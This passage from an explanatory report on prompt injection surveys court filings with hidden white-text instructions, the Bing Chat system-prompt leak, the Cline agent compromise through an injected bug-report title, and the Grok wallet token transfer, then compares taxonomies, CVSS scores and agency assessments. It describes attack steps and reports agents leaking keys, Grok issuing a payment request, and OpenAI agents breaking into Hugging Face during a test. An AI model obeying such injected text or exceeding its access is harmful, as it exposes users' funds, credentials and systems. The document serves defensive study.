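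The attempts with the best public documentation come from court cases, because judges explain their decisions in writing. On 12 May 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Pará, Brazil, penalised two lawyers for putting white text on a white background in a petition. AI Incident Database's *Report 7314* (2026) reproduces an official statement that Galileu, an AI tool used across Brazil's labour courts, had detected the attempted manipulation and alerted the judge. Sagin's *Quando a petição vira armadilha* calls the decision Brazil's first public precedent for punishing lawyers over prompt injection and puts the claim at R$842,500.87. The penalty was 10% of that, about R$84,250.

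Accounts differ on whose AI the lawyers were targeting. Mintz's *AI Prompt Injections* (2026) describes the court's AI as the target. But according to Elias, Matias Advogados' *Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), the text was an instruction to write a superficial defence that left the supporting documents unchallenged. Courts do not write defences, so the lawyers may have been targeting software used by the other side, in which case Galileu detected an attack meant for a different system.

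Galileu detected another hidden instruction in Bahia, where a labour court sanctioned a lawyer in July, according to the OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026). The judiciary in Minas Gerais issued CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026) to guide its judges on how to identify and punish the practice.

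The first known American case came in *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*. Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself in the Connecticut Superior Court, filed motions in July 2026 with instructions for any AI that might review them. The instructions were in white 3-point type, according to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*. They told the AI to agree with Elliott's arguments and, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026), also called for relief that the clerk had already denied.

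Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading the filings on paper. He sanctioned the plaintiff, Elliott, on 6 August, and Holland & Hart's *Hidden in Plain Sight* reports that the penalty was the loss of electronic filing. According to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), an AI-generated summary, the attack could not have worked on the court because the court does not use AI. In the terms of NIST's risk guide, an attack had certainly started, but the chance that it would do harm was close to zero.

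In all three cases, the documented penalties fell on the people who hid the text.

### Leaked instructions

Some attacks on live products succeeded but had little effect. In the best-known case, a Stanford student got Bing Chat to reveal its system prompt by asking it to disregard its earlier instructions. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the leak exposed the codename "Sydney", limits on the chatbot's behaviour and its operating rules. Microsoft confirmed that the leaked text was genuine. The incident record dates the leak to February 2023, the month Microsoft launched Bing Chat, although some official papers give the year as 2022.

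The hidden text included a rule against disclosing it, so Microsoft was relying on one instruction to protect the others. The student overrode that rule with another instruction. Snapchat's My AI also disclosed its system prompt the same year.

A leaked system prompt can matter more to a small developer whose product consists largely of that prompt. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* recounts how researchers extracted the system prompts of 52 out of 100 popular apps in OpenAI's GPT Store, even though the developers had tried to prevent leaks. One was a mathematics assistant with more than 11 million conversations. Its developer used a joke hidden in the prompt to confirm that the copy was authentic. A competitor could use such a copy to build a rival app, but no developer in these accounts reported a financial loss.

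### The Cline break-in

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up an agent based on Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could submit a report, the software pasted the report's title into the agent's prompt, and the agent could run commands. Adnan Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that an instruction in the title could make the agent install a package that would run the attacker's code on the machine handling the report. The attack worked every time Khan tried it on a copy of Cline's repository.

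That machine had few permissions, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that published Cline's nightly test versions. An attacker could flood the cache until GitHub deleted the genuine files, replace them with altered ones, and wait for the nightly job to load them, which had access to the credentials for publishing Cline to its users.

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no substantive answer despite several attempts, and published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable agent within 30 minutes. It also began replacing its credentials, but Rizwan (2026) admits in *Post-mortem*, the company's own account, that it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public library from which developers install software, so the exposed token still worked.

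On 17 February someone used that token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The altered version was available for about eight hours. The Hacker News (2026) reported roughly 4,000 downloads, and Microsoft observed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and a researcher at Endor Labs judged the overall impact low. The attacker could have used the same access to distribute malware.

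The link to prompt injection is strong but circumstantial. Khan saw signs of tampering in nightly jobs that failed between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public. Khan considered the bug-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but was not certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a particular bug report with an injection in its title. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* hedges its account with "reportedly".

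Even if the injection gave the attacker initial access, the attack also depended on the shared cache and Cline's mistake with the token. Cline has since stopped running the AI agent on bug reports, stopped using caches in jobs that handle publishing credentials, and replaced its long-lived npm tokens. In similar settings, researchers showed that text hidden in proposed code changes could make agents from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft reveal access keys, according to Cybernews' *Claude Code's preview pane could leak your secrets*.

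### The Grok wallet

The clearest financial loss involved Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, and Bankrbot, a service that makes cryptocurrency payments in response to posts. The service automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. On 4 May 2026 an X user posted a message in Morse code and asked Grok to translate it. Grok's public reply contained a plain-English request for Bankrbot to send 3 billion DRB tokens to the user's wallet, and Bankrbot sent them.

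CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) valued the tokens at between $155,000 and $200,000. Before the attack, the user had reportedly sent Grok's wallet a digital membership token that expanded what the wallet could do. The attacker's post is no longer available, so its exact wording is uncertain, but the transfer appears on a public blockchain.

The attack combined direct and indirect injection. The user addressed Grok directly, and Bankrbot then treated Grok's reply as a command from the wallet's owner. The flaw was that Grok's public posts could authorize payments, since translating a message is normal behavior for Grok. An earlier version of Bankr had a fixed rule to ignore Grok's replies for this reason, but Bankr's developers left it out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger block and pointed to an existing setting that stops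 posts on X from triggering payments.

A Bankr developer said that 80% of the funds had come back. The remaining 20%, worth about $31,000 to $40,000, was still under discussion, and the attacker may have kept some of it as an informal reward for finding the flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* lists token holders among those harmed, since the recipient reportedly sold the tokens soon after the transfer.

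When Wang and colleagues rebuilt the episode offline, none of the five current models they tested repeated the mistake in the main runs, but Llama-3.1-8B, a much older and smaller model, did. The results for the current models are encouraging, but a payment service that acts on a chatbot's public posts is still exposed to any new trick that works on the chatbot.

### Neighbouring cases and the final count

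Some larger losses cited in discussions of AI attacks had causes other than prompt injection. In August 2025 attackers compromised Nx, a widely used package for software developers, and published victims' credentials online. Their malware also tried to use AI coding tools on the victims' computers to search for sensitive files, but it was already running on those machines and could collect credentials without the tools. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to complete a test of their hacking abilities, without anyone having injected an instruction.

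Two of the 17 cases below, those of Cline and the Grok wallet, have documented victims who lost money or control of a system. Cline's users were also victims. There are four cases if we also count Microsoft, whose chatbot's instructions leaked, and the recruitment startup whose Twitter bot embarrassed it in 2022.

| Case | Level of evidence | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|
| Morris II | Laboratory demonstration | None |
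| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Demonstration on a live product | None known |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT Deep Research, 2025 | Demonstration on a live product | None known |
| GeminiJack, Gemini Enterprise, 2025 | Demonstration on a live product | None known |
| GitLab's coding assistant, 2025 | Demonstration on a live product | None known |
| GitHub bug report | Demonstration on a live product | None known |
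| Bunq's banking assistant, 2026 | Demonstration on a live product | None known |
| Cursor's built-in browser, 2026 | Demonstration on a live product | None known |
| Amazon Q extension, July 2025 | Attempt in the wild | None; the malicious code failed to run |
| Planted AGENTS.md file, 2026 | Attempt in the wild | None; security software stopped it |
| Parauapebas petition, May 2026 | Attempt in the wild | None; the court's AI tool flagged it |
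| Bahia filing, July 2026 | Attempt in the wild | None; the court's AI tool flagged it |
| *Elliott*, July 2026 | Attempt in the wild | None; the judge found the text |
| Recruitment startup's Twitter bot, September 2022 | Successful attack | Embarrassment |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Successful attack | Disclosure of the system prompt |
| Cline, February 2026 | Successful attack with a victim; injection the probable entry point | Stolen publishing credential; unwanted software in a release with about 4,000 downloads |
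| Grok wallet, May 2026 | Successful attack with a victim | Transfer of tokens worth $155,000–200,000, with 80% returned |

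## How do the main taxonomies and scoring systems classify it?

A security team could classify EchoLeak, the email attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, under at least five public schemes. OWASP's two lists help developers decide which risks to tackle first. Defenders can use ATLAS to describe an attacker's moves, and NIST's taxonomy gives researchers and officials a shared vocabulary. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists the mistakes that leave software open to attack. Counts of prompt injections depend on which definition is used.

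### OWASP's two lists

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications lists prompt injection under the code LLM01. According to a summary by Respan, a company that sells testing tools for AI applications, the August 2026 edition defines it as input that alters a language model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. The input can be a user's message, a retrieved document, an image, a sound recording, the output of a tool or the application's own saved memory.

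A filter that scans only text will miss an instruction inside an image or audio file, but a model that can process those formats may follow it. Some assistants also keep notes between conversations. If an injected instruction gets into those notes, it can return in every later session, even after the user has deleted the email or closed the web page it came from.

OWASP defines prompt injection by its effect on the model, so it does not require an attacker. The previous edition's entry, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, explicitly included users who trigger unexpected behaviour by accident, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the 2026 entry as covering legitimate users too. Under this definition, a customer causes a prompt injection if pasting an old instruction manual into a chatbot accidentally makes it behave unexpectedly.

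Several other entries on the list describe what an injection can lead to. LLM02 covers the disclosure of sensitive information. LLM03, excessive agency, covers systems with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need, whatever made the model misbehave. The leak of Bing Chat's system prompt would now come under LLM08, hidden context exposure. LLM10 covers software that passes a model's output to another program without checking it properly. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that entry now includes programs that automatically fetch outside resources named in the output, which is how EchoLeak sent data out through an image request. The codes also need a year, because LLM06 meant excessive agency in 2025 and means uncontrolled consumption of computing resources in 2026.

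OWASP released a second list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, in December 2025. Its first entry, ASI01, is Agent Goal Hijack, in which an attacker changes an agent's objective. OWASP uses the older list for a model that is a component of an application and the newer one for a model that takes actions. As a rule of thumb, CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* recommends the older list alone for a system that only generates text, and both lists once the system can call a tool, write to another system or hand work to another agent. Under this rule, a CV-scoring tool would need only the older list until it could email candidates.

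### Attackers' techniques and goals

MITRE, a US nonprofit that runs federal research centres, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques that attackers use against AI systems. ATLAS divides an attack into steps, one of which is *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051). In this step, the attacker crafts input that makes a model act in unintended ways, sometimes to gain a first foothold for later steps. In the Cline break-in, for example, a defender could record the injected bug report under AML.T0051, and the cache tampering and the use of the stolen token as separate steps, each with its own possible defence.

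MITRE lists three variants of the technique. *Direct* and *Indirect* follow the usual division, while *Triggered* covers instructions that a user's action or another event activates, perhaps after the attacker has planted them in the victim's environment.

EchoLeak fits the indirect variant most clearly, because Copilot retrieved the attacker's email while working for someone else. It also resembles the triggered variant, since the email had no effect until an employee asked a question. The definitions overlap because the indirect variant is defined by how the text reaches the model and the triggered variant by what activates it.

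NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2 E2025, sorts attacks by the attacker's goal and the access the attack requires. An attacker may want to make a generative system unavailable, corrupt its output, obtain private information or misuse the system to produce forbidden material. A direct attack requires only the ability to send the model a message, while an indirect attack requires control over something the model will read.

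EchoLeak is therefore an indirect attack on privacy. If the same email had told Copilot to give employees false sales figures, NIST would classify it as an attack on integrity instead, but the ATLAS code would stay the same.

### The developer's mistake

MITRE also maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which describes flaws by their causes. *CWE-1427*, added in November 2024, applies when a developer builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the model unable to distinguish the data from the developer's instructions, even if no one has attacked the system.

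MITRE classes CWE-1427 as a type of command injection, CWE-77, and some of its advice reflects the assumption that the NCSC's David C warns against. MITRE rates cleaning the input as highly effective. In its example of a joke-telling agent with a secret in its system prompt, it also says that adding an instruction never to reveal the secret leaves the risk "significantly mitigated". A student overrode a similar instruction in Bing Chat. MITRE's further advice that developers keep secrets out of the prompt altogether is sounder.

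Another of its examples has a more reliable fix. The application explains the difference between two CWE entries, so it needs only two CWE codes as input, and the developer can reject any input that isn't in that format. Few applications can be this strict, because inputs such as CVs and emails have no fixed format to check against.

The entry is also unclear about indirect injection. In the description, MITRE warns developers about untrusted material from outside sources, including documents an application retrieves. But in its notes for analysts, MITRE advises that a different CWE might be needed when the core problem is trusting a third-party source, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Most of the serious demonstrations against office assistants and coding agents have been indirect, so an analyst could reasonably leave many of them out of the category.

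Microsoft did not use CWE-1427 for EchoLeak, although the entry was already seven months old. INCIBE, the Spanish cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw under CWE-77 in its copy of the vulnerability record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025). A change history in yack.one's *CVE-2025-32711* shows that the classification changed on 20 February 2026 to CWE-74, a broader category that covers injection of any kind. The researchers who found EchoLeak proposed their own category, "LLM Scope Violation", which Field Effect, a security company, describes as a flaw that makes a model leak privileged internal data without the user intending it.

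### Where the definitions conflict

In the recruitment tool example, CWE-1427 describes the cause, which is that the developer joined CVs to the employer's instructions. AML.T0051 describes the technique the candidate used, which was hiding text in the file. ASI01 would describe the consequence if the tool were an agent and began working to get the candidate hired.

These distinctions affect which cases qualify. Matthew Elliott, the litigant in Connecticut who hid white text in court filings, attempted the technique that ATLAS lists. But the court used no AI, so the case does not meet OWASP's definition, which requires a change in a model's behaviour. CWE-1427 does not apply either, because it covers prompts that developers build and there was none here.

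The taxonomies also classify jailbreaks differently. OWASP counts them as a kind of direct prompt injection. ATLAS lists them as a separate technique, AML.T0054, according to a document hosted by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, but MITRE's definition of direct injection includes misusing a model to generate harmful content, as many jailbreaks do. A user who talks a bare model into giving dangerous advice would therefore count as a case of prompt injection under OWASP, might count under ATLAS, and probably would not count under CWE-1427.

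| Scheme | What the entry names | Does a jailbreak count? | Where EchoLeak belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 | A risk, defined by its effect on the model | Yes, as a form of direct injection | LLM01, plus LLM02 for the leak and LLM10 for the image request |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | A consequence | Only if it redirects an agent | ASI01, if Copilot counts as an agent |
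| MITRE ATLAS | A technique | It has its own entry, with some overlap | AML.T0051.001, Indirect |
| NIST AI 100-2 E2025 | An attack, sorted by goal and access | NIST defines it by its aim, so one message can be both | Indirect prompt injection, to compromise privacy |
| CWE | A cause | It may need a different entry | CWE-74; previously CWE-77 |

Microsoft assigned the CWE codes in the last row. The other placements follow from the definitions. To make such translation easier, OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities to controls in 25 frameworks. A link helps a company find relevant controls, but it does not make the linked entries equivalent for counting.

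### How CVSS scored EchoLeak

Most organisations rate a flaw's severity separately from its classification, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives a score from 0 to 10. The public database GCVE (2025) lists two CVSS 3.1 ratings for EchoLeak: 9.3 ("critical") from Microsoft and 7.5 ("high") from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs.

| Metric | Microsoft | NVD |
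|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | Network |
| Attack complexity | Low | Low |
| Privileges required | None | None |
| User interaction | None | None |
| Scope | Changed | Unchanged |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | Low | None |
| Loss of availability | None | None |
| **Base score** | **9.3** | **7.5** |

The list of choices is called the vector. Most of the choices stand for fixed numbers. The first four measure how easy the attack is, and Microsoft and NVD agreed on all of them:

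exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.9

CVSS assigns 0.56 to a high loss, 0.22 to a low loss and 0 to no loss. NVD found a high loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity or availability, which gives an impact of 6.42 × 0.56, or about 3.6. Adding the unrounded exploitability and impact gives 7.48, which CVSS rounds up to 7.5.

Microsoft also found a low loss of integrity. CVSS combines the two losses as 1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.22), or about 0.66. The remaining difference is scope, which *VulStamp* (2025) explains as whether the component that suffers the damage is the one that contains the flaw. Microsoft judged that it was not, perhaps because a weakness in Copilot exposed email and files held in other systems. A changed scope brings in a different impact formula, which gives about 4.7, and multiplies the total by 1.08:

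1.08 × (4.72 + 3.89) ≈ 9.3

Changing the Scope value alone would have raised NVD's score from 7.5 to 8.6. Either value is defensible, since Copilot can be seen as a separate program or as part of one Microsoft 365 service.

Microsoft and NVD agreed that EchoLeak required no user interaction, but this is also debatable. The employee didn't have to click anything but did have to ask Copilot a question. If an analyst counted that question as user interaction, Microsoft's score would fall to 8.2 (high) and NVD's to 6.5 (medium). Analysts who accept the same facts about EchoLeak can therefore rate it medium, high or critical.

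Microsoft's full vector also records that nobody had shown working exploit code and that an official fix existed. These adjustments lower the score from 9.3 to 8.1, although news reports usually gave the higher figure.

The GCVE record includes two other measures that separate severity from use by attackers. In June 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, marked EchoLeak's technical impact as "total" and its exploitation as "none". On 16 November 2026 the Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimated a 7.2% chance that attackers would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days, higher than for about 94% of scored flaws. Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its servers 18 months earlier, so even a probability estimate can be a poor guide to current risk.

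### A flaw that works some of the time

An SQL injection that works on a vulnerable page will normally work again, but a prompt injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next with identical text, because a model's output can vary. MITRE therefore advises developers to run each test several times and to test again whenever the model changes.

CVSS barely accounts for how often an injection succeeds. Its closest metric, attack complexity, is either "low", meaning that an attacker can expect repeatable success, or "high", meaning that success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. An injection that works once in 100 attempts and one that works half the time could both be "high". Changing the setting from "low" to "high" would lower Microsoft's score for EchoLeak from 9.3 to 7.5 in either case. Yet even the less reliable injection becomes dangerous if an attacker can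 repeat it often enough.

The CVSS base score is meant to measure severity, not risk, and leaves likelihood to other tools. A company that treats a score of 9.3 as an estimate of its risk is misreading it.

The severity of prompt injection is hard to rate. MITRE calls the consequences "entirely contextual", ranging from offensive language to an attacker running code on the machine. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) applies CVSS to an attack that steers a clinical system's recommendations. The researchers had to estimate the ease of attack from published flaws in other software. They rated the loss of integrity as high, which gives an impact score of 3.6. NVD gave the same impact score to leaked office documents, because CVSS 3.1 measures damage to information and systems and has no metric for injury to a patient.

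Other researchers have found that the scores depend heavily on the method. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) rated the same threats with CVSS 3.1 and with an older OWASP method that considers an attacker's motive. Six threats were "critical" under the OWASP method, but none were under CVSS. Most forms of jailbreak were rated equally severe. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined agents' skills and reports a mean CVSS 4.0 score of 3.57, which is "low", for those with prompt injection. It argues that fixed scoring misses threats carried by instructions, such as a skill that tells an agent where to send data. However, its alternative relies on a language model's judgement, and a difference between that judgement and the CVSS score does not show which is right.

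### What OWASP's scoring system changes

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) extends CVSS to account for the features of the agent that contains the flaw. The current version dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). An analyst starts with a CVSS 4.0 base score and then rates ten "amplification factors", which include autonomy, memory and interaction with other agents, according to the security company Lakera. The calculation also includes a threat multiplier and an allowance for safeguards.

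Two companies could therefore give the same flaw different scores if one runs an assistant that drafts replies for a person to check and the other runs an agent that remembers past conversations and sends email on its own. This answers much of the complaint about context but does less to address the problem of probability. Unpredictable behaviour is another amplifying factor that raises an AIVSS score, whereas an unreliable exploit can lower a CVSS score, but neither adjustment measures how often an attack works.

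Rating autonomy or memory also takes judgement. The ratings are ranks, so the step from "none" to "some" need not add as much danger as the step from "some" to "full", but adding up the ratings treats the steps as equal. OWASP's method includes a caveat about this.

The AIVSS document ranks ten agent risks by severity, based on expert judgment. Tool misuse is first, and "Agent Goal and Instruction Manipulation", the entry closest to prompt injection, is tenth. OWASP's other lists put prompt injection and goal hijacking at the top. These rankings may not conflict, because OWASP also gives hidden prompts as a cause of tool misuse. An injection that makes an agent delete files could fit the first AIVSS category as well as the tenth.

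According to Spektion, a security company, AIVSS depends on a published vulnerability record with a CVSS 4.0 score. EchoLeak has a record, but its scores use CVSS 3.1, so an analyst would first have to work out a 4.0 score. Many other cases have no record.

### Cases without a CVE number

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue assigns reference numbers to publicly disclosed flaws, such as CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak. These numbers mainly let software makers, their customers and security tools refer to the same flaw and check whether it has been fixed, a purpose that many prompt injections do not suit.

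Some prompt injection cases involve no product flaw that could be assigned a number, as when lawyers in Brazil hid text in a petition. In others, such as the planted AGENTS.md file, the agent is working as its maker designed it to. A model's general tendency to follow text it reads is even harder to record, since there may be no faulty line of code and no version without the problem.

Hosted services are another gap in the catalogue. EchoLeak's record is tagged "exclusively hosted service", meaning the software runs only on the provider's machines. The provider of such a service can fix a flaw quietly and has little commercial reason to publish a record that labels it "critical". Microsoft assigned EchoLeak's number itself, as large software companies commonly do for their own products. An assistant that one bank builds for its own customers, like Bunq's, is even less likely to appear, because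 the catalogue is meant for software that many organisations share.

OWASP's summaries of attacks reflect these gaps. In its round-up of the third quarter of 2026, OWASP matched each case to its two lists but gave CVE numbers only "where available".

A case that gets a number can still be hard to find. GCVE's *CWE-1427* page listed 19 vulnerabilities under the prompt-injection weakness, and vuln.today's *CWE-1427* page listed 17, with an average score of 6.7 and none rated "critical". EchoLeak is missing from any such count because Microsoft filed it under CWE-74. The vuln.today list also includes a flaw in a Johnson Controls installer that loads the wrong files, which by its description is unrelated to language models.

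Attacks that combine several flaws can also be classified in more than one way. In one of MITRE's examples, an injected prompt causes a database tool to run the attacker's Python code. An analyst could file that under prompt injection or code injection, so a search for only one of those categories might miss it. Respan reports that the incidents behind OWASP's 2026 ranking came partly from public vulnerability databases, so the same problem affects that collection.

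## What have government agencies concluded, and on what evidence?

Government agencies broadly agree that applications built on language models are vulnerable to prompt injection and that no current defence removes the weakness. Few estimate how likely an attack is, and their public assessments describe hardly any attacks they observed themselves. Most of their evidence comes from security companies, academic researchers and OWASP.

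Agencies can rely on second-hand evidence to establish that a product is vulnerable, because one convincing demonstration is enough, whoever carries it out. Second-hand reports are much weaker evidence of how often attackers exploit the vulnerability, because an agency that repeats another body's judgement provides no new information about attacks.

### Agreement on the weakness

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reached the broadest conclusion. Its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025), a short briefing on malicious use of generative AI, states that no current generative AI system is immune to such use. Citing NIST and others, it adds that nobody can fully secure an AI system of any kind.

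However, GAO's examples are all jailbreaks. In one, a user asks the model to play a character who ignores the rules. In another, called "crescendo", the user moves towards forbidden material in small, harmless-looking steps. The last uses two or more AI systems to reword a request until some version gets through. GAO never uses the term "prompt injection", so its briefing is weak support for claims about instructions hidden in emails or web pages. Its explanation, that generative AI has difficulty telling harmless requests from malicious instructions, does cover both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

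Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has written guidance on evasion attacks, including prompt injection, for developers and IT managers in companies and public authorities that run a pre-trained model such as OpenAI's GPT. "Evasion attack" is an older term in machine-learning security for input that makes a finished model misbehave, as opposed to tampering with the model's training. According to Security Affairs' *Germany’s BSI issues guidelines to counter evasion attacks targeting LLMs*, the recommended countermeasures make attacks considerably harder to carry out and can reduce the harm, but they do not guarantee immunity.

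By August 2025, BSI and its French counterpart, ANSSI, had also released a joint paper, which ANSSI's *Design Principles for LLM-based Systems with Zero Trust* (2026) describes as a set of principles for deploying language models securely. Privacy Daily's *French, German Watchdogs Issue Zero-Trust Guidance for LLM Design* (2025) reports the paper's conclusion that indirect prompt injection can use hidden instructions to make a model leak data without the user knowing. Such attacks can also threaten a system's availability and the integrity of its output. The agencies therefore warn organisations not to blindly trust the output or automated actions of a system that may be compromised.

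"Zero trust" in the title means that software keeps checking users, devices and systems even when they are inside the organisation's network. EchoLeak shows why that matters for an assistant, because it relied on Copilot's trust in the employee's mailbox and in one of Microsoft's own services.

An agency can reach conclusions like these by studying how models process text and testing a few products, without knowing how many people are attempting attacks. Agencies can therefore agree on the weakness even if few incidents have been recorded, and their agreement does not explain why there are so few.

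### How worried are Irish public bodies?

NCSC-IE's *NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the use of AI by Irish government departments and other public bodies. The agency reviewed published standards, guidelines and industry reports, surveyed public bodies and interviewed representatives of some of them. The assessment lists prompt injection first among nine main types of threat, but it doesn't present the order as a ranking or score any of the nine for likelihood or impact. Each organisation is meant to use the document as a baseline and assess its own risk.

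Prompt injection plays a small part in the rest of the assessment. None of NCSC-IE's five fictional scenarios of AI systems going wrong begins with a prompt injection. In the closest one, a criminal manipulates agents that process tax returns into issuing fraudulent refunds, but gets in through a flaw in the platform that coordinates the agents. The closing table of risks, arranged by stages in the life of an AI system, does not mention prompt injection either. The assessment's real cases include two examples, the Bing Chat leak and EchoLeak.

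NCSC-IE offered its survey to 77 people representing public bodies. Twelve responded, from eight government departments and four agencies. One question asked how concerned they were about each of nine risks. For "prompt injection or jailbreaking attacks", the answers were split 17%, 75% and 8%, or two, nine and one of the 12 respondents. This probably means that one was very concerned, nine were somewhat concerned, and two were unconcerned or did not know.

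Read in the same way, the survey puts prompt injection last of the nine by the number of people who were very concerned:

| Risk | Very concerned, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| AI-generated malware or phishing | 10 |
| Staff using AI tools without approval | 7 |
| Supply-chain risk from AI vendors | 6 |
| Data leakage through AI use | 5 |
| Compromise of identification and verification | 5 |
| Adversarial attacks using AI | 4 |
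| Regulatory breaches | 3 |
| Model poisoning | 2 |
| Prompt injection or jailbreaking | 1 |

This result is weak evidence. Even if the 12 respondents had been a random sample of the 77, the 95% confidence interval for the number of very concerned people among all 77 would run from 1 to 27. But the 12 chose to reply, and people who answer a survey about AI security may differ from those who ignore it.

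The categories also overlap. Five respondents were very concerned about data leakage through AI use, which is the harm EchoLeak could have caused. A security officer worried about that kind of theft might have given data leakage the highest rating and prompt injection a lower one. The combined category also groups staff who jailbreak a chatbot with strangers who hide instructions in an email, though they pose very different problems for a government department.

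A simpler explanation for the moderate concern is that these organisations did not yet have much to attack. Seven of the 12 offered staff a cloud-based language model, and six of those seven limited it to some users. If an assistant has few users and little access to internal systems, a security officer can reasonably worry more about phishing.

About seven survey respondents planned to pilot new AI tools within a year, while three planned new security controls. Half named access to skilled staff as a challenge. These answers are better evidence of future exposure than the concern ratings are of the threat. None of the published questions covered attempted attacks on respondents' systems, so the survey cannot show how often they happen.

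### The case for "likely an increasing threat"

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) is a nonprofit, but it runs the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), through which American state, local, tribal and territorial governments exchange information about cyber threats. In March 2026, CIS judged that prompt injection is "likely an increasing threat" to those governments, citing their adoption of generative AI, the technology's susceptibility to such attacks, and attackers' intent. The evidence is stronger for some of these grounds than for others.

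The evidence is strongest on how widely government employees use generative AI. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports that CIS drew on a 2025 survey by NASCIO, the association of state chief information officers. Of the 51 state and territorial officers surveyed, 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

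If each government that uses the technology faces the same chance of attack as before, the increase from 53 to 82 governments would alone raise the expected number attacked by about 55%. An assessor can therefore call the threat "increasing" without having recorded any incidents. But this calculation doesn't show how common attacks are, and a very rare event would still be rare after a 55% increase.

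The survey is also a rough measure of exposure. It covers only states and territories, but the judgement also applies to towns, counties and tribal governments. It also counts governments whose staff draft letters with a chatbot together with those whose staff let an agent read the public's email, which are far more exposed.

CIS gives the same explanation as the NCSC for why generative AI systems are susceptible to prompt injection. Its supporting examples, which Help Net Security describes as proof-of-concept scenarios, include the Morris II worm and GeminiJack. In another demonstration, instructions hidden in a documentation page made Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, send pieces of code and details of a cloud access key to an outside service that its default settings already listed as approved.

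CIS also traces prompt injection to research from 2013, nine years before the attack had its name and several years before the first GPT model. CIS must therefore be using the term for a wider family of attacks on machine learning. The early date matters little to its judgement, but it makes the attack seem older than it is.

Intent is the weakest of the three grounds. In its summary, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) states that attackers are "already testing" prompt injection to steal information, gain access to systems and keep that access, "according to open-source reporting". Testing could mean a handful of experiments or the early stage of a campaign. CIS could have cited anonymized reports of such attacks from MS-ISAC members, so its use of public sources suggests that it had few. Members may still have been attacked, because a government may not notice an injection or may not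 want it made public.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS) used stronger language when it promoted the paper. In its press release of 1 April, *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), senior director of threat intelligence TJ Sayers calls prompt injection "a real and immediate risk". The release also mentions real-world examples in which attackers used prompt injection to steal credentials and internal documents.

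The examples that Help Net Security describes do not support that last statement. Three are demonstrations, and the fourth, the altered Amazon Q extension, was a real attack that failed and was meant to destroy rather than steal. None involves a government victim. "Likely an increasing threat" is a fair reading of CIS's evidence, but the press release overstates how well the harm is documented.

### What a count of incidents can reveal

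The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, instead starts its annual Threat Landscape from recorded incidents. According to ENISA's *Cyber Threats*, the report combines open sources with the agency's own threat intelligence. Its figures might therefore seem the best place to check whether prompt injection is as common as its reputation suggests.

In its October 2025 report, ENISA (2025) analysed 4,875 incidents. It concluded from public evidence that misuse of AI tools happens more often than direct attempts to compromise AI systems, a comparison that official agencies rarely make. It cited researchers' proofs of concept as evidence that attackers could turn AI systems to malicious purposes.

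The September 2026 edition treats AI applications more plainly as targets. Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target* (2026) reports that ENISA bases this on their exposure, since they may connect to sensitive files, credentials, browser sessions and development environments. ENISA's main finding about AI in 2025 still concerned attackers' own use of it, often "in a supporting role", according to Professional Security's *EU Threat Landscape*. ENISA also publishes a broader assessment every two years. TechCentral.ie's *European cyber security watchdog* reports that the latest one rates the overall threat level in the EU as "substantial", and discusses AI only as a tool for attackers.

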